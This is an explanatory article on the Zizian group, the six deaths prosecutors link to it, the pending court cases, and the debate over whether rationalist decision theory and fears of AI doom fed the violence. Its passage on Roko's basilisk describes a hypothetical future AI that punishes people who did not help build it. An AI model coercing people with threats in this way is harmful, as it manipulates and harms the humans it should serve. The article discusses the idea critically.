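# The Zizian killings and the debate over rationalist ideas, AI doom and radicalization

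## The group, the six deaths and the court cases

The Zizians are a loose group of people around the American blogger Ziz LaSota. Police and prosecutors link them to six violent deaths in the United States, three in 2022 and three in 2025. Outsiders coined the name, and the people it refers to reject it and deny being a group or having a leader. Most are transgender or non-binary, and several trained as programmers or mathematicians. WHYY's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*, an Associated Press story from February 2026, reported that seven of them were in jail in three states, all awaiting trial. Published reports record no verdict in any of the homicide cases up to December 2026, so claims about who did what are still largely allegations.

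### LaSota and the rationalist community

The group broke away from the rationalist community, a movement devoted to better reasoning that grew up around the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky and the internet forum LessWrong. Its social center is the San Francisco Bay Area. Much of the community worries about artificial intelligence, and Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to work on the problem. He argues that nobody knows how to give acceptable goals to a machine far more capable than people, and that such a machine with other goals would probably kill everyone. "AI doom" is shorthand for the view that advanced AI is likely to end humanity unless its development stops or someone finds a way to make it safe. Rationalists disagree considerably about how likely that is. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which came out of the same circle, runs workshops on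 reasoning that many people attended before going on to work on AI risk. The community also overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with one's money and career.

LaSota earned a degree in computer engineering from the University of Alaska Fairbanks in 2013, interned at NASA, and started but did not finish a master's degree in Illinois. She was an avid reader of LessWrong and of Yudkowsky's serial novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, and she moved to the Bay Area hoping to help with AI risk. On her blog, Sinceriously, she developed her own moral and psychological system. It combined anarchism and strict veganism with a theory that the two hemispheres of a brain can have different values and even different genders. It also included a view of decision-making and punishment that critics later treated as central to the story.

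To avoid high Bay Area rents, LaSota decided to live on the water, and in 2017 she began recruiting for what she called the Rationalist Fleet. She and a few friends lived on sailboats in Berkeley, then bought a World War II-era tugboat, renamed it Caleb and sailed it from Alaska to Pillar Point Harbor, south of San Francisco. They could not keep up with the repairs and eventually abandoned it. Some of them moved into trailers and converted box trucks. Curtis Lind, who kept a boat in the same harbor, offered them space on a lot he owned in Vallejo, northeast of San Francisco.

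By then LaSota had fallen out with the institutions that had drawn her to California. CFAR stopped inviting her to its events after staff raised concerns about her. She and her associates accused CFAR and MIRI of discriminating against trans women, ignoring animal welfare in their plans for safe AI, and using donors' money to pay off a former staff member who had accused MIRI's leaders of serious misconduct.

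In November 2019, four of them protested over these grievances at a retreat center in Occidental, in Sonoma County, where CFAR was holding an event. LaSota and her friend Emma Borhanian wore robes and masks, and some attendees felt threatened. After a 911 call, the police wrongly believed that the protesters had weapons. Children were at the center for a separate event, which helps explain why the police responded so forcefully. Officers arrested all four protesters, and a SWAT team then cleared the site because of a supposed fifth protester with a hatchet, who was actually a maintenance worker.

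The protesters said that CFAR employees had knowingly given the police a false report. They sued the county, alleging wrongful arrest, excessive force and mockery of their gender, but a court dismissed the suit. A member of the rationalist community anonymously published a warning that called them a cult and named them "Zizians". One of the four protesters pleaded no contest to misdemeanor charges in 2026 and has described breaking with the others in 2022. No one has reported a link between this person and the later killings. The protest is the group's only known confrontation with an organization concerned with AI.

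In August 2022, Borhanian reported that LaSota had drowned in a boating accident. According to WHYY, authorities allege that LaSota faked her death to escape the charges from the protest.

### The attack on Curtis Lind, November 2022

The first death arose from a dispute between Lind, a landlord, and his tenants, who were members of the group. During the pandemic, they allegedly stopped paying him rent and put locks on trailers meant for other people. Lind sued for the unpaid rent. One tenant allegedly brandished a knife at him, and he began carrying a pistol.

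On November 15, 2022, Lind, then 80, went to the lot because someone had asked him to fix a water leak. By his own account, several people attacked him there. They hit him on the head, blinded him in one eye and stabbed him, leaving about 50 puncture wounds and a samurai sword through his body. When he regained consciousness, he fired a gun, killing Borhanian, 31, and wounding Alexander Leatham, another of the four protesters from 2019.

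Prosecutors charged Leatham and a second tenant, Suri Dao, with attempted murder. According to VTDigger, they allege that the two lured Lind to the lot and attacked him with knives and a sword. Lind fired the shot that killed Borhanian, but the two are also charged with murder for that death, on the theory that their attack provoked him to shoot in self-defense. Police contacted LaSota during the investigation but did not charge her. Dao's lawyer, Brian Ford, says Dao is not guilty. Leatham has been in and out of court since the 2019 arrests, and Open Vallejo's *How a California math genius spiraled into Zizian ideology and violence* (2025) uses records from those cases to describe her beliefs, which others in the group appear to share. The records show much of what Leatham thought but do not by themselves connect her beliefs to the attack, for which the rent dispute is a more ordinary explanation.

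After four years, the case has still not gone before a jury. It was about to in December 2025, when Ford argued that Dao was not mentally fit to stand trial. Washington Examiner's *Proceedings paused against ‘Zizian’ murder suspect following competency claims* describes a judge unsure what to make of Dao's apparent unresponsiveness. Asked whether it was deliberate, the judge said, "It looks like it might be," and a doctor was assigned to find out. An attempted-escape charge was added in October 2026, and the trial is now set for January 2027. Courthouse News reports past escape attempts by both defendants, and prosecutors say that Dao once faked a seizure to get out of a cell and gave police several false names, including "Joshua of Nazareth". Suri Dao may not be a real name either. Leatham has repeatedly told the court that she has been discriminated against and tortured in custody because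 of her gender identity. Ford, who does not represent her, called her statements deeply troubling and said they should be investigated.

### Richard and Rita Zajko, December 2022

Michelle Zajko got to know LaSota in 2022, and the two grew close while grieving Borhanian. On January 2, 2023, Pennsylvania state police went to check on Zajko's parents at their house in Chester Heights, outside Philadelphia, and found both dead. Rita Zajko, 69, had been shot in the back of the head. Richard Zajko, 72, had wounds in his right hand and his temple. Investigators concluded, partly from a neighbor's doorbell recording, that the couple had died on New Year's Eve.

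That month, police searching a Philadelphia hotel room for the weapon found LaSota, who had supposedly drowned five months earlier. They arrested her for disorderly conduct and interfering with the investigation. A court released her on $10,000 unsecured bail, which required no upfront payment, and by December 2023 she had stopped attending hearings.

Nobody was charged over the deaths themselves for three and a half years, until the district attorney of Delaware County charged Michelle Zajko with two counts of first-degree murder on June 24, 2026. *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that the killings took place on her 30th birthday and that the authorities do not believe she acted alone. The evidence may be largely circumstantial, since the district attorney described a long, complicated investigation that had still produced no "smoking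 gun" (Barmann, 2026, *One of the Zizian Cult Members Has Now Been Charged*).

Zajko had denied any part in the deaths well before she was charged. WHYY describes a handwritten court filing in which she called the couple her "adoptive guardians" and suggested that her father might have shot her mother and then himself. Her alleged motive is less clear than those alleged in Vallejo.

### Lind's murder, January 2025

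Lind survived the sword attack and became an important witness against Leatham and Dao, but he never testified. On January 17, 2025, someone stabbed him and cut his throat outside the gate of his Vallejo property, killing him at age 82.

Prosecutors charged Maximilian Snyder, a 22-year-old data scientist, with murder, and allege that he killed Lind to keep him from giving evidence. *Suri Dao*, Open Vallejo's index of its court coverage, lists a March 26, 2025 report that a defendant linked to the Zizians had pleaded not guilty to capital murder, the charge Snyder faces. Snyder dictated a long letter addressed to Yudkowsky over the phone from jail. He was still awaiting trial in February 2026.

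If the prosecutors are right, this killing followed directly from the first attack. Two members of the group were facing long sentences, and the victim's testimony could have convicted them. Someone could act on that motive without any opinion about AI, but it doesn't explain why a person with no reported part in the rent dispute would kill for those involved.

### The shooting in Vermont, January 2025

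Three days later, two more people died on Interstate 91 in Coventry, Vermont, about ten miles from the Canadian border. They were David Maland, a 44-year-old Border Patrol agent, and Ophelia Bauckholt, a German mathematics graduate and former Wall Street trader whom court papers and many news reports call Felix. Bauckholt had become interested in the rationalist community after a CFAR event in 2019 and had cut off her friends in the fall of 2023. Her companion, Teresa Youngblut, survived with a gunshot wound. Youngblut connects this case to the one in Vallejo because she and Snyder appear to have applied for a marriage license together.

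Federal agents had watched the pair on and off for nearly a week, after a hotel employee reported them for wearing black tactical clothing and carrying what looked like a gun. The pair told agents they had come to buy property. On the afternoon of January 20, Maland pulled over their Prius for an immigration inspection. According to law enforcement accounts, a government database showed Bauckholt's visa as expired, though it was current. Youngblut then allegedly drew a handgun and fired, Bauckholt allegedly reached for one, and another agent shot them both. In the car, officers found ammunition, night-vision equipment, two-way radios and phones wrapped in foil. Nobody has alleged that the pair had planned to attack Maland, and by the government's own account the stop prompted the shooting.

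MCAC's *DOJ considers new charges for Zizian, does not oppose filing extension* (2025) lists Youngblut's first two charges as using a deadly weapon against a federal officer and discharging a firearm during a violent crime. A murder charge followed in August 2025 and made her eligible for the death penalty, according to Associated Press' *New murder charge makes member of cultlike Zizian group eligible* (2025). Prosecutors have given notice that they will seek a death sentence. She has pleaded not guilty.

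Her lawyers dispute the official account of the stop. In a July 1, 2026 motion, they wrote that the agents were trying to detain the two for "alien smuggling" despite knowing that Bauckholt's visa was valid, according to Elder-Connors's *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting* (2026). If that is right, the mistaken database entry does not explain the stop. In a filing quoted in Keays's *‘Substantial concerns’* (2026), the defense also questions the "accuracy and forthrightness" of officers' statements. Her lawyer, Steven Barth, says he waited 18 months for the government's evidence and received little of it. He is particularly worried that recordings on officers' personal phones could be lost, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence* (2026). These objections bear on how far the early police account can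 be trusted, though the defense does not claim in them that someone else fired first.

The court has moved slowly. In July, Judge Christina Reiss refused the defense a hearing on changes to how records in the case are screened (Keays, 2026, *Judge denies Youngblut's bid to change record screening*). On September 28 she held the first hearing in more than a year. *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’* (Keays, 2026) describes her as impatient with the exchange of evidence, which she said she would now supervise. She told the two sides to agree on a timetable for pretrial motions or she would impose one, and set the next hearing for November 23.

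### The Maryland arrests and LaSota's own case

LaSota was still at large when Maland died. On February 16, 2025, a landowner near Frostburg, in western Maryland, called the police about strangers dressed in black who had parked box trucks near his house and asked to stay. A state trooper who had just heard about an Associated Press article on the Zizians, published the day before, arrested LaSota, Michelle Zajko and another associate, Daniel Blank.

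The state charged them with trespassing, hindering an officer, several gun offenses and possession of LSD with intent to deliver. WHYY reports that their trial, due in February 2026, was postponed to June after Zajko fired her lawyer. The trooper also wrote that Blank was under investigation for the double homicide in Pennsylvania, but no one had charged him with it at the time of that report. Blank's lawyer has argued that associating with the other two is no reason to hold him. Zajko also faces a federal complaint alleging that she lied to a Vermont gun dealer, and the authorities accuse her of supplying the guns that Youngblut and Bauckholt carried.

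No published account of the charges in these cases reports that a charging document mentions AI. The charges concern killings, weapons, drugs, trespass and a false statement. When news reports mention AI, they usually do so in describing the group's beliefs, alongside veganism, animal rights and gender identity. The parts of Zajko's long handwritten motions that WHYY quotes are about the police and the Border Patrol. She says that the government murdered Bauckholt, framed Youngblut and arrested the three in Maryland to stop them from clearing her. This does not settle what moved anyone to violence, since prosecutors need to prove acts and intent but don't have to address a defendant's philosophy. But anyone who traces the deaths to fear of AI has to find the evidence outside the charges.

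LaSota, whom the authorities describe as the group's apparent leader, faces no charge over any of the six deaths. Her most serious reported case is a federal one in Baltimore, where a grand jury indicted her in June 2025 for possessing guns and ammunition as a fugitive from justice. The charge carries a maximum sentence of 15 years. She pleaded not guilty that November and has argued that the charge violates her Second Amendment right to bear arms. In March 2026 her lawyer asked for a review of her fitness to stand trial, saying that she could not follow the proceedings and had accused the judge of belonging to an organized crime ring. The judge ordered the review. By November 12 the case had resumed, and LaSota was set to represent herself, according to Fenton (2026), in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*.

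## The case that rationalist ideas led to the violence

No reported charge in these cases mentions AI, so writers who blame rationalist ideas for the deaths have had to argue from LaSota's blog, the memories of people who knew her, and the anonymous warning that gave the Zizians their name. Max Read made an early attempt in his newsletter, about a week after the Vermont shooting. He predicted that reporters would publish at least two long features on the group within six months. Evan Ratliff then wrote one for Wired, J. Oliver Conroy one for the Guardian and Christopher Beam one for the New York Times. The headlines on Conroy's and Beam's pieces both mentioned the wish to save people from AI alongside the killings. The San Francisco Chronicle looked into breakdowns and suicides among people close to the rationalist community.

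In *How did Rationalism lead to the creation of a murder cult?*, Ingram described the group as holding an extreme version of rationalist philosophy. That could mean at least three things. LaSota's associates may have concluded from a rationalist theory of choice that they should never give in. The belief that AI might soon kill everyone may have made small quarrels seem enormous. Rationalists may also be too willing to follow an argument to a strange conclusion and act on it. Any of these could be true without the others, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

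*The Zizians*, the fullest summary of the group's doctrines, was written by an opponent under the pseudonym Apollo Mojave after the 2019 protest to warn readers not to join. Parts of it match LaSota's own writing. Mojave reported that LaSota sorted people by whether one, both or neither of their brain hemispheres was "good". In *Net Negative*, her long post about a 2016 CFAR workshop, LaSota called Yudkowsky "single good", and in a comment under it she wrote of "double goods". But in another comment there she complained of a "smear site", apparently Mojave's, and denied being a Benthamite, saying she had never thought, as Jeremy Bentham did, that pleasure and pain were all that mattered.

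### Functional decision theory and blackmail

Functional decision theory is about how to choose when others can predict the choice. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares proposed it as a successor to timeless decision theory, the term LaSota used.

The standard example is Newcomb's problem. A player faces an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box containing either $1 million or nothing. The player may take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor who is usually right has already put the million in the closed box if she expected the player to take only that box, or left it empty if she expected the player to take both.

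Under causal decision theory, the usual rival, the player considers only what the choice can cause. The money is already in the box or it isn't, so taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor made her prediction by working out what the player's way of deciding would produce, so the player should choose as if determining both the prediction and the actual choice. If she is right with probability *p*, someone who takes one box expects $1,000,000*p*, and someone who takes both expects $1,000 + $1,000,000(1−*p*). Taking one box has the higher expected payoff once *p* exceeds 0.5005, which is only slightly better than a coin toss.

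Blackmail works in a similar way but requires a much more accurate predictor. Suppose a victim loses 10 by giving in and 100 if the blackmailer carries out the threat. The blackmailer threatens only people he expects to give in, and he predicts correctly with probability *p*. Someone who always gives in receives a threat with probability *p* and expects to lose 10*p*. Someone who always refuses receives a threat only by mistake, with probability 1−*p*, and expects to lose 100(1−*p*). Refusing is better only if 100(1−*p*) is less than 10*p*, so *p* must be greater than 10/11, or about 91 percent. If the blackmailer is right 99 percent of the time, the average loss is 1 for refusing and 9.9 for giving in. At 80 percent, it is 20 for refusing and 8 for giving in.

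Refusing can be the better choice because blackmailers may threaten refusers less often. With these numbers, it is better only if refusers are threatened less than a tenth as often as yielders. The requirement gets stricter as the threatened harm grows, which makes the argument harder to apply to matters of life and death. If the harm is 10,000 instead of 100, the blackmailer must predict people's responses correctly more than 99.9 percent of the time before refusing makes sense.

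The case is different if the blackmailer is replaced by police officers with a warrant, who come whether or not they expect the suspect to resist. The suspect loses 10 by yielding and 100 by refusing. Refusing has no compensating benefit, because the officers did not pick their suspect by predicting who would give in. A person who followed functional decision theory would therefore go quietly. If enough people were known to fight every arrest, the police might decide that some arrests weren't worth making. But the police have a policy too, and if the state let off everyone who fought, many more people would soon fight.

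### The rule against surrender

According to Mojave, the Zizians think it is never valid to surrender. They reason that anyone who gives in was already the kind of person others can force, and that being willing to fight bitterly deters people from trying. Mojave conceded that this is often a reasonable way to think, but objected that LaSota and her friends applied it everywhere, regardless of who was stronger. Mojave suspected that it explained why the 2019 protesters screamed at armed police, but called this speculation.

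It is unclear how much of the rule is LaSota's. Read thought it sounded like her but could not find it in her writing, though some passages come close. In *Net Negative* she recalled threatening to write a damaging post about a senior CFAR figure. She justified the threat by arguing that if the right thing were always to surrender, "the right thing would always lose," and added, "Deterrence was necessary." But in the same post she said that in 2016 she didn't really believe in applying timeless decision theory between humans. If she came to hold the rule as Mojave stated it, she probably did so later.

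In a comment under the post, LaSota wrote that, to avoid being a pawn of other people's predictions, one must sometimes do things that are like "driving straight in chicken against a universe with no verbalizably visible driver". In the game of chicken, two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who will obviously never swerve can win, because the other driver sees this and swerves. If nobody is driving the other car, refusing to swerve only causes a crash. The same is true of the officers with the warrant, and LaSota was recommending that one sometimes refuse to swerve even then. Her example was her decision to publish accusations against people at CFAR and MIRI, which is a long way from physically attacking someone. Still, the comment is the clearest place in her own writing where she applies the reasoning without the condition it depends on, that the opponent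 responds to one's policy.

The other departure from the theory is the step from refusing to attacking. The refuser in the blackmail example doesn't hurt anyone; she declines to pay and suffers the consequences. LaSota went further in posts reproduced in *LaSota's Attitudes Toward Violence* (2025), a wiki page whose own text is mostly AI-written. In November 2019 she described an argument with a friend on the tugboat Caleb. She had said that if the two of them could not agree on when retaliation should stop, and this left them in "a runaway positive feedback loop of revenge, so be it," and that they might as well try to kill each other there and then. In another post that day, about sexual assault, she recalled that part of her had wanted to attack a man "for timeless reasons".

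She also argued for treating such attacks as defensive. In a post called "punching evil", she wrote that a malicious defamation suit over a true statement was not a peaceful act, and that there was no moral obligation to refrain from self-defense against someone who used the state in this way. She called such people "vampires". Her argument depends heavily on a moral claim about who struck first, which does not come from decision theory. Anyone who accepts that claim can see a lawsuit, an eviction or an arrest as the first attack. The Nation (2025) summarized LaSota's teaching as including "violent escalation when necessary", and someone who held this view could often judge escalation necessary.

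A defender of the group might answer, correctly, that retaliation can deter people too, and functional decision theory allows a policy of revenge where the policy prevents enough harm. LaSota seems to have believed that it usually would. In 2020 she wrote that, from what she had heard, cycles of vengeance tended to de-escalate. But that is a factual claim, and the Vallejo case counts against it. Curtis Lind armed himself after an alleged knife threat, and he fired when he was later attacked.

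### Schwarz's objection

So far the fault lies with how people applied the theory. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, later argued in *On Functional Decision Theory* that the theory is wrong about blackmail even when applied correctly.

Schwarz imagines someone who could escape ruin by paying a blackmailer one dollar, once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but can make mistakes, and the victim is certain never to be in such a position again. Under functional decision theory, the victim should refuse, because people who would refuse are rarely blackmailed. He finds this insane, because the threat has already arrived and "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." With the numbers used above, someone who has received the blackmailer's letter can lose either 10 or 100, however accurate the prediction is.

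Schwarz admitted that neither side could prove its verdict from neutral premises, but he disputed the claim that followers of the theory do better overall. They do better if one counts the threats they never receive, but worse if one compares only people already facing a threat, and they could do worse over a lifetime if someone set out to punish people for following the theory. He also showed that the theory can recommend acting for the sake of something already settled. Suppose a man is sure that having children would make him miserable, and believes that his father faced the same choice and followed the same theory. If the theory had ruled against having children, the man might never have existed, so the theory favors his having them.

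A more technical difficulty is that a decision procedure is like a mathematical function, with a fixed output for each input. To evaluate an option, one has to suppose that the function gives an output it does not give, like supposing that 2 + 2 is 5. Schwarz pointed out that nobody has a good account of how to work out what would follow. Yudkowsky and Soares listed this as the main open question.

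If Schwarz is right, the theory's defenders can't blame everything on misuse, because even a careful follower would sometimes accept ruin to avoid paying a dollar, though the ruin would be the follower's own. Schwarz also noted that ordinary pride deters blackmail in the same way, because blackmailers will avoid anyone they know would rather be ruined than submit. In the case of the killings, a refusal to back down is therefore weak evidence of anyone's decision theory, since many people who have never heard of Newcomb's problem also refuse to back down.

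### Roko's basilisk and the punishment of meat eaters

Acausal reasoning also lies behind Roko's basilisk, which gets a lot of attention in accounts of the group. In 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko imagined a powerful future AI that would do so much good it ought to exist as soon as possible. People would have worked harder to build it if they had expected punishment for not helping, so the AI punishes everyone who knew of the idea and did nothing. The punishment comes too late to speed up the AI's creation, so it makes sense only if people today can predict it and the AI reasons as though their predictions depended on its choice. According to *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020), the argument needs at least four premises that almost nobody outside LessWrong shares. Yudkowsky banned discussion of it, but it's not clear how seriously the forum took it.

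The blackmail example suggests that people can protect themselves by being willing to ignore threats, since an AI that predicts people well gains nothing by threatening those who would ignore it. LaSota's published answer is similar, though she put it in moral terms. She recalled telling friends that she was "suffering from basilisks" and refusing to share the details for fear of doing harm. Later she claimed that she would do the right thing even if she suffered eternally for it: "If you would do evil in the depths of hell, you are evil."

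Mojave said instead that LaSota overcame her anxiety by trying to become a basilisk herself. She supposedly wanted "Nuremberg Trials" for people who had eaten meat, held after the singularity, when machines far surpass human intelligence. Mojave said she did not write about this publicly. New Humanist's *Several killings have been linked to a movement that calls itself “rationalist”* reported a related belief that any superintelligent AI would agree with LaSota about animals and punish people who ate them.

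The group's own documents support part of this. The pamphlet for the 2019 protest, which Read also quoted, includes the line "Good will destroy hell and punish all those who would build it". In an email to a MIRI employee before the protest, LaSota wrote that the one crime deserving hell in her religion was "lifting an evil god to heaven" and feeding one's fellow sentient beings to it. Since she described meat eaters as having created hell on Earth, Mojave was probably right that she meant people building an AI that would serve humans and not animals. The claim about trials for ordinary meat eaters comes only from Mojave. When someone asked LaSota in 2016 what she would want after the singularity, she gave a gentler answer. She wanted to walk through an endless meadow, mourn every animal whose suffering she had seen, and then let go of her anger.

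These ideas are hard to connect to the particular people who were killed. A doctrine that condemns everyone who eats meat applies to nearly everyone, so it can't explain why someone killed the landlord or the border agent. At most, it could have made killing easier to excuse.

### The fate of the world

The argument from urgency starts with the calculation that, with eight billion people alive, an action that changes humanity's chance of survival by one in a billion saves or loses eight lives on average. Counting future generations makes the number far larger. A person who believes that working on AI risk has this kind of effect may see anything that helps or hinders the work as more important than ordinary obligations.

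*Net Negative* describes what it was like to live this way. LaSota recalled killing four ants in a bathtub because moving them might have made her late for work, which she thought would probably be worse for the world. During one talk at the workshop, the CFAR figure was about to leave because of the heat. LaSota squeezed into a bush to make room in the shade, because the conversation "potentially concerned the fate of the world". For the same reason, she answered sexual questions that she found intrusive. These talks were about whether she was likely to be "net negative", meaning that her efforts would do more harm than good, and the answer was yes. She offered to leave the community for good if a small panel agreed, and she considered suicide.

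In 2016 the enormous stakes, if anything, made LaSota more deferential, because she distrusted her own judgment and wanted others to check it. But in later comments under the same post, she wrote that if AI risk is as important as people around her said, then she had "a monopoly on paths to victory for good in this world." The stakes were the same, but she no longer thought anyone else was fit to judge her, and she believed the institutions she had trusted were corrupt. This suggests that urgency amplifies whatever else a person believes, which is a weaker claim than the one many readers would take from the headlines. No one has produced a text in which one of the defendants applies this reasoning about stakes to Lind's rent or to a traffic stop.

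The Chronicle's report adds personal stories to the evidence for the urgency argument, though they don't concern the killings. SFist's *Possible Suicide Cluster Linked to Zizian Group on Top of Killings* (2025) summarized the Chronicle's account of two people who had breakdowns after becoming heavily involved with the Berkeley rationalists. One of them, who went to jail for an assault committed during the breakdown, spoke of the "inherent stress in concluding that humanity is heading toward an apocalypse". That belief is plausibly a real burden. But SFist noted that the two may already have been vulnerable, and two cases are little evidence of how often such beliefs make people ill.

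### Acting on strange conclusions

Read mostly blamed rationalist culture. LessWrong's description of the people who would fit in there includes a willingness to change their minds and to reach weird conclusions if the arguments seem valid. Read considered these good qualities individually, but argued that together they describe someone who feels inadequate, wants friends and self-improvement, and can be talked into almost anything. In his view, most people can dismiss an elaborate case for doing something terrible because it sounds nuts, but rationalists feel obliged to find the flaw, and if they can't, they may feel obliged to act.

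He pointed to other inward-looking groups around the movement, a pattern that Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* later examined through interviews. A former member of one, Leverage Research, described hours of group sessions to remove "demons" that rivals had supposedly planted in people's minds. According to *Rationalism and EA on the Behind the Bastards podcast*, Robert Evans thought rationalism was fertile ground for cults, though he did not call it a cult in his podcast series on the Zizians.

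LaSota took ideas literally, and New Humanist reported that she and her friends had this reputation while they were still welcome at rationalist gatherings. *Net Negative* also records the community holding her back. She arrived at the 2016 workshop with a plan to raise money for AI safety through a business that would get around prostitution laws. The CFAR figure told her it was a bad idea because the field would lose legitimacy if people associated it with anything "sketch", and she dropped the plan. That kind of check depends on trust, which was gone once LaSota had turned against CFAR and was talking mostly to people who agreed with her.

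She largely invented what she taught those people. By Mojave's account, she told recruits that each hemisphere of the brain was a separate person with a fixed moral character. She said that both of hers were good, which was true of one person in 400, and that recruits nearly always had one good hemisphere at most. She encouraged them to pull away from family and partners and to try sleeping with half the brain at a time, which left them exhausted and disoriented. Two people who had been in contact with her, Maia Pasek and Jay Winterford, died by suicide in 2018 and 2021. Pasek's girlfriend told the Chronicle that several things had probably contributed. CFAR's director, Anna Salamon, said that LaSota had bragged about her theory's effect on Pasek, though she acknowledged that "bragged" was her own interpretation. Salamon also conceded that the community had unwittingly created a breeding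 ground for a cult.

All three arguments rely heavily on what LaSota wrote, and she is not charged with any of the killings. Connecting her ideas with the violence therefore requires evidence that other people held them and acted on them. The blogger Jessica Taylor, who knew Ophelia Bauckholt, called her "somewhat of a Ziz fan". Michelle Zajko wrote in an open letter from jail that LaSota had saved her life but was "not my leader", and that Maximilian Snyder did not belong to their group. Zajko has obvious reasons to say so, but the accounts of 2025 document LaSota's thinking far better than they document what the accused believed at the time of the killings.

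## How rationalists answer the charge

Many rationalists had met some of the people involved in the killings of January 2025. That month, Pace (2025) posted *Thread for Sense-Making on Recent Murders and How to Sanely Respond*, inviting LessWrong readers to share what they knew. Pace encouraged them to use pseudonyms and warned them not to post anything that might provoke the killers. One commenter remembered Ophelia Bauckholt as a "nonviolent nerd" and asked how to tell if a friend was starting to change in the same way. Others defended the community, and nearly every defense drew an objection from another rationalist.

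### Exclusion and warnings

The most direct defense is that the community had shut LaSota out years earlier. According to commenters in Pace's thread, several community leaders had informally stopped inviting her to events by 2019, and CFAR refunded her ticket to that year's alumni reunion and told her not to come. She came anyway, to protest. A LessWrong moderator then banned her and a fellow protester, Gwen Danielson, for three months, citing their aggressive behavior offline and declining to judge their accusations against CFAR. By April 2020, a ban list for meetups connected with the blog Slate Star Codex included a "Z*", probably LaSota. Mojave's warning was online by then, and another followed on Medium in February 2023.

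CFAR's own record is worse than this suggests, because it admitted LaSota to a program despite having good reason to keep her out. Bauman and Brown (2025) reported that she attended three CFAR events between 2014 and 2018, the last a month-long summer fellowship. Two years before the fellowship, a senior CFAR figure had told her that her efforts would probably do more harm than good. Anna Salamon tried to persuade the joint CFAR and MIRI admissions committee to reject LaSota, but the committee overruled Salamon. She said that during the program she was "physically afraid in a way I've never been with anyone else".

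It is less clear what the committee should have treated as decisive. One commenter in Pace's thread asked whether it should have been the black robes, the new name or the homemade psychology, since odd clothes, names and beliefs were all normal among rationalists. Yudkowsky similarly told the New York Times in July 2025, in a statement quoted by SFist, that early rationalists had thought it important to tolerate weird people. He said some of the newcomers this attracted were "genuinely crazy", in a way that spread to susceptible people.

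The warnings had limits too. Most meetup organizers didn't know the ban list existed, and another person on it became the main speaker at an online event. The Medium article came out after the first attack on Lind and the deaths of the Zajkos. One commenter in Pace's thread had been worried about Maximilian Snyder for some time. After the Vermont shooting, the commenter and some friends tried to think of anyone else who might be becoming radicalized, and came up only with Snyder. He was soon arrested for Lind's murder, and the commenter wrote that "apparently a ball was dropped."

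Exclusion can also do harm, because it leaves people with fewer friends who might talk them out of something. The community now seems willing to accept that risk. Danielson's 2026 post *(Re)introduction of a rationalist dragon, and clarifications on Ziz’s character* describes leaving LaSota's circle in March 2022, before any of the killings. A moderator left the post up but said Danielson could not expect to publish others until at least after the trials. The moderator admitted fearing that even replying might lead someone to attempt murder. Nobody has charged Danielson over the deaths.

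### Did LaSota misread the theory?

Another defense is that LaSota got decision theory wrong. Yudkowsky has argued that a rational agent should do at least as well as a rock, unless someone is willing to take a loss to punish its particular way of deciding. In a remark quoted in *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025), he wrote that an agent gains from being able to respond to offers of trade but not from being able to respond to threats. Nobody profits from blackmailing a rock, because a rock never pays, but a rock doesn't retaliate either. The remark is about threats in general, and on this view the theory recommends ignoring them rather than escalating.

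This is a good answer to the rule that one must always escalate, though the theory still allows revenge where it deters enough harm. A commenter in Pace's thread objected to the claim that LaSota had "done the math". Theories of this kind aren't fully formalized, and the parts that are formalized take an enormous amount of computation. But that applies equally to anyone else who tries to live by the theory, so they are relying on intuition too.

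Rationalists disagree about what the theory recommends, even in a case they know well. In the replies to Danielson's post, they argued about the money MIRI had paid to a former staff member who was making accusations against it. One user thought that any payment meant giving in. Another estimated the sum at $20,000 to $60,000 and argued that this was too little for more than six months of effort to tempt anyone else to try. That user also complained that people read Yudkowsky on decision theory, draw "extremely confident conclusions" about how everyone should behave, and then enforce them, which would make LaSota's mistake an extreme case of a common one.

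Maia Pasek may have been another case. A man who hosted Pasek in Berlin, apparently before Pasek had any contact with LaSota, said he could recall nobody who took timeless decision theory more seriously. He thought Pasek had said stealing was acceptable when the theory favored it, though he didn't believe Pasek had ever acted on this. The conversations had taken place eight or nine years earlier, and he said his memory was poor.

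Danielson supplied some evidence that the theory mattered less than critics suppose. When asked whether it had led the 2019 protesters to resist the police, Danielson said no. By Danielson's account, at least Danielson and LaSota had been following lawyers on YouTube who advised people to keep quiet, sign nothing and ask for an attorney. Danielson has an interest in making the protest sound ordinary, but Mojave's contrary explanation was only a guess.

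### Other causes

Other rationalists put more weight on what LaSota's followers went through. According to SFist, Salamon said LaSota gathered vulnerable, isolated trans women around her and manipulated them, partly by depriving them of food and sleep. New Humanist also suggested that feeling marginalized may have made the group's members easier to draw in. One commenter in Pace's thread thought extreme stress could make people feel that others' choices depended on their own far more than they did, and that decision theory would then seem to confirm the feeling. The commenter called this explanation very speculative, and it would still give the theory a part in what happened.

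Danielson's recovery fits the idea that isolation sustained the beliefs. After leaving, Danielson moved to a small town, still deeply distrustful of anyone who wasn't vegan. Meat eaters there were repeatedly kind, with no selfish motive that Danielson could find, and Danielson eventually gave up the theory that such people were rotten underneath.

Mental illness is harder to assess. Courts have considered whether Suri Dao and LaSota are fit to stand trial, but fitness depends on whether they can follow the proceedings now, after long periods in jail, so it is weak evidence of anyone's state of mind in 2022. Some rationalists also blamed their community's tolerance of drugs, but others replied that LaSota avoided drugs.

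Another argument is that political beliefs from outside rationalism are to blame. One commenter summarized a podcast in which a sympathizer of LaSota's traced the group's extreme actions to radical veganism and left-wing anarchism, including the beliefs that people who eat meat are complicit in atrocities, that landlords are parasites and that the government has no legitimate authority. Someone objected that very few people who believe such things kill anyone. Another replied that militants of this kind have killed before, citing West Germany's Red Army Faction and the Bonnot Gang, a group of French anarchists in the early 20th century.

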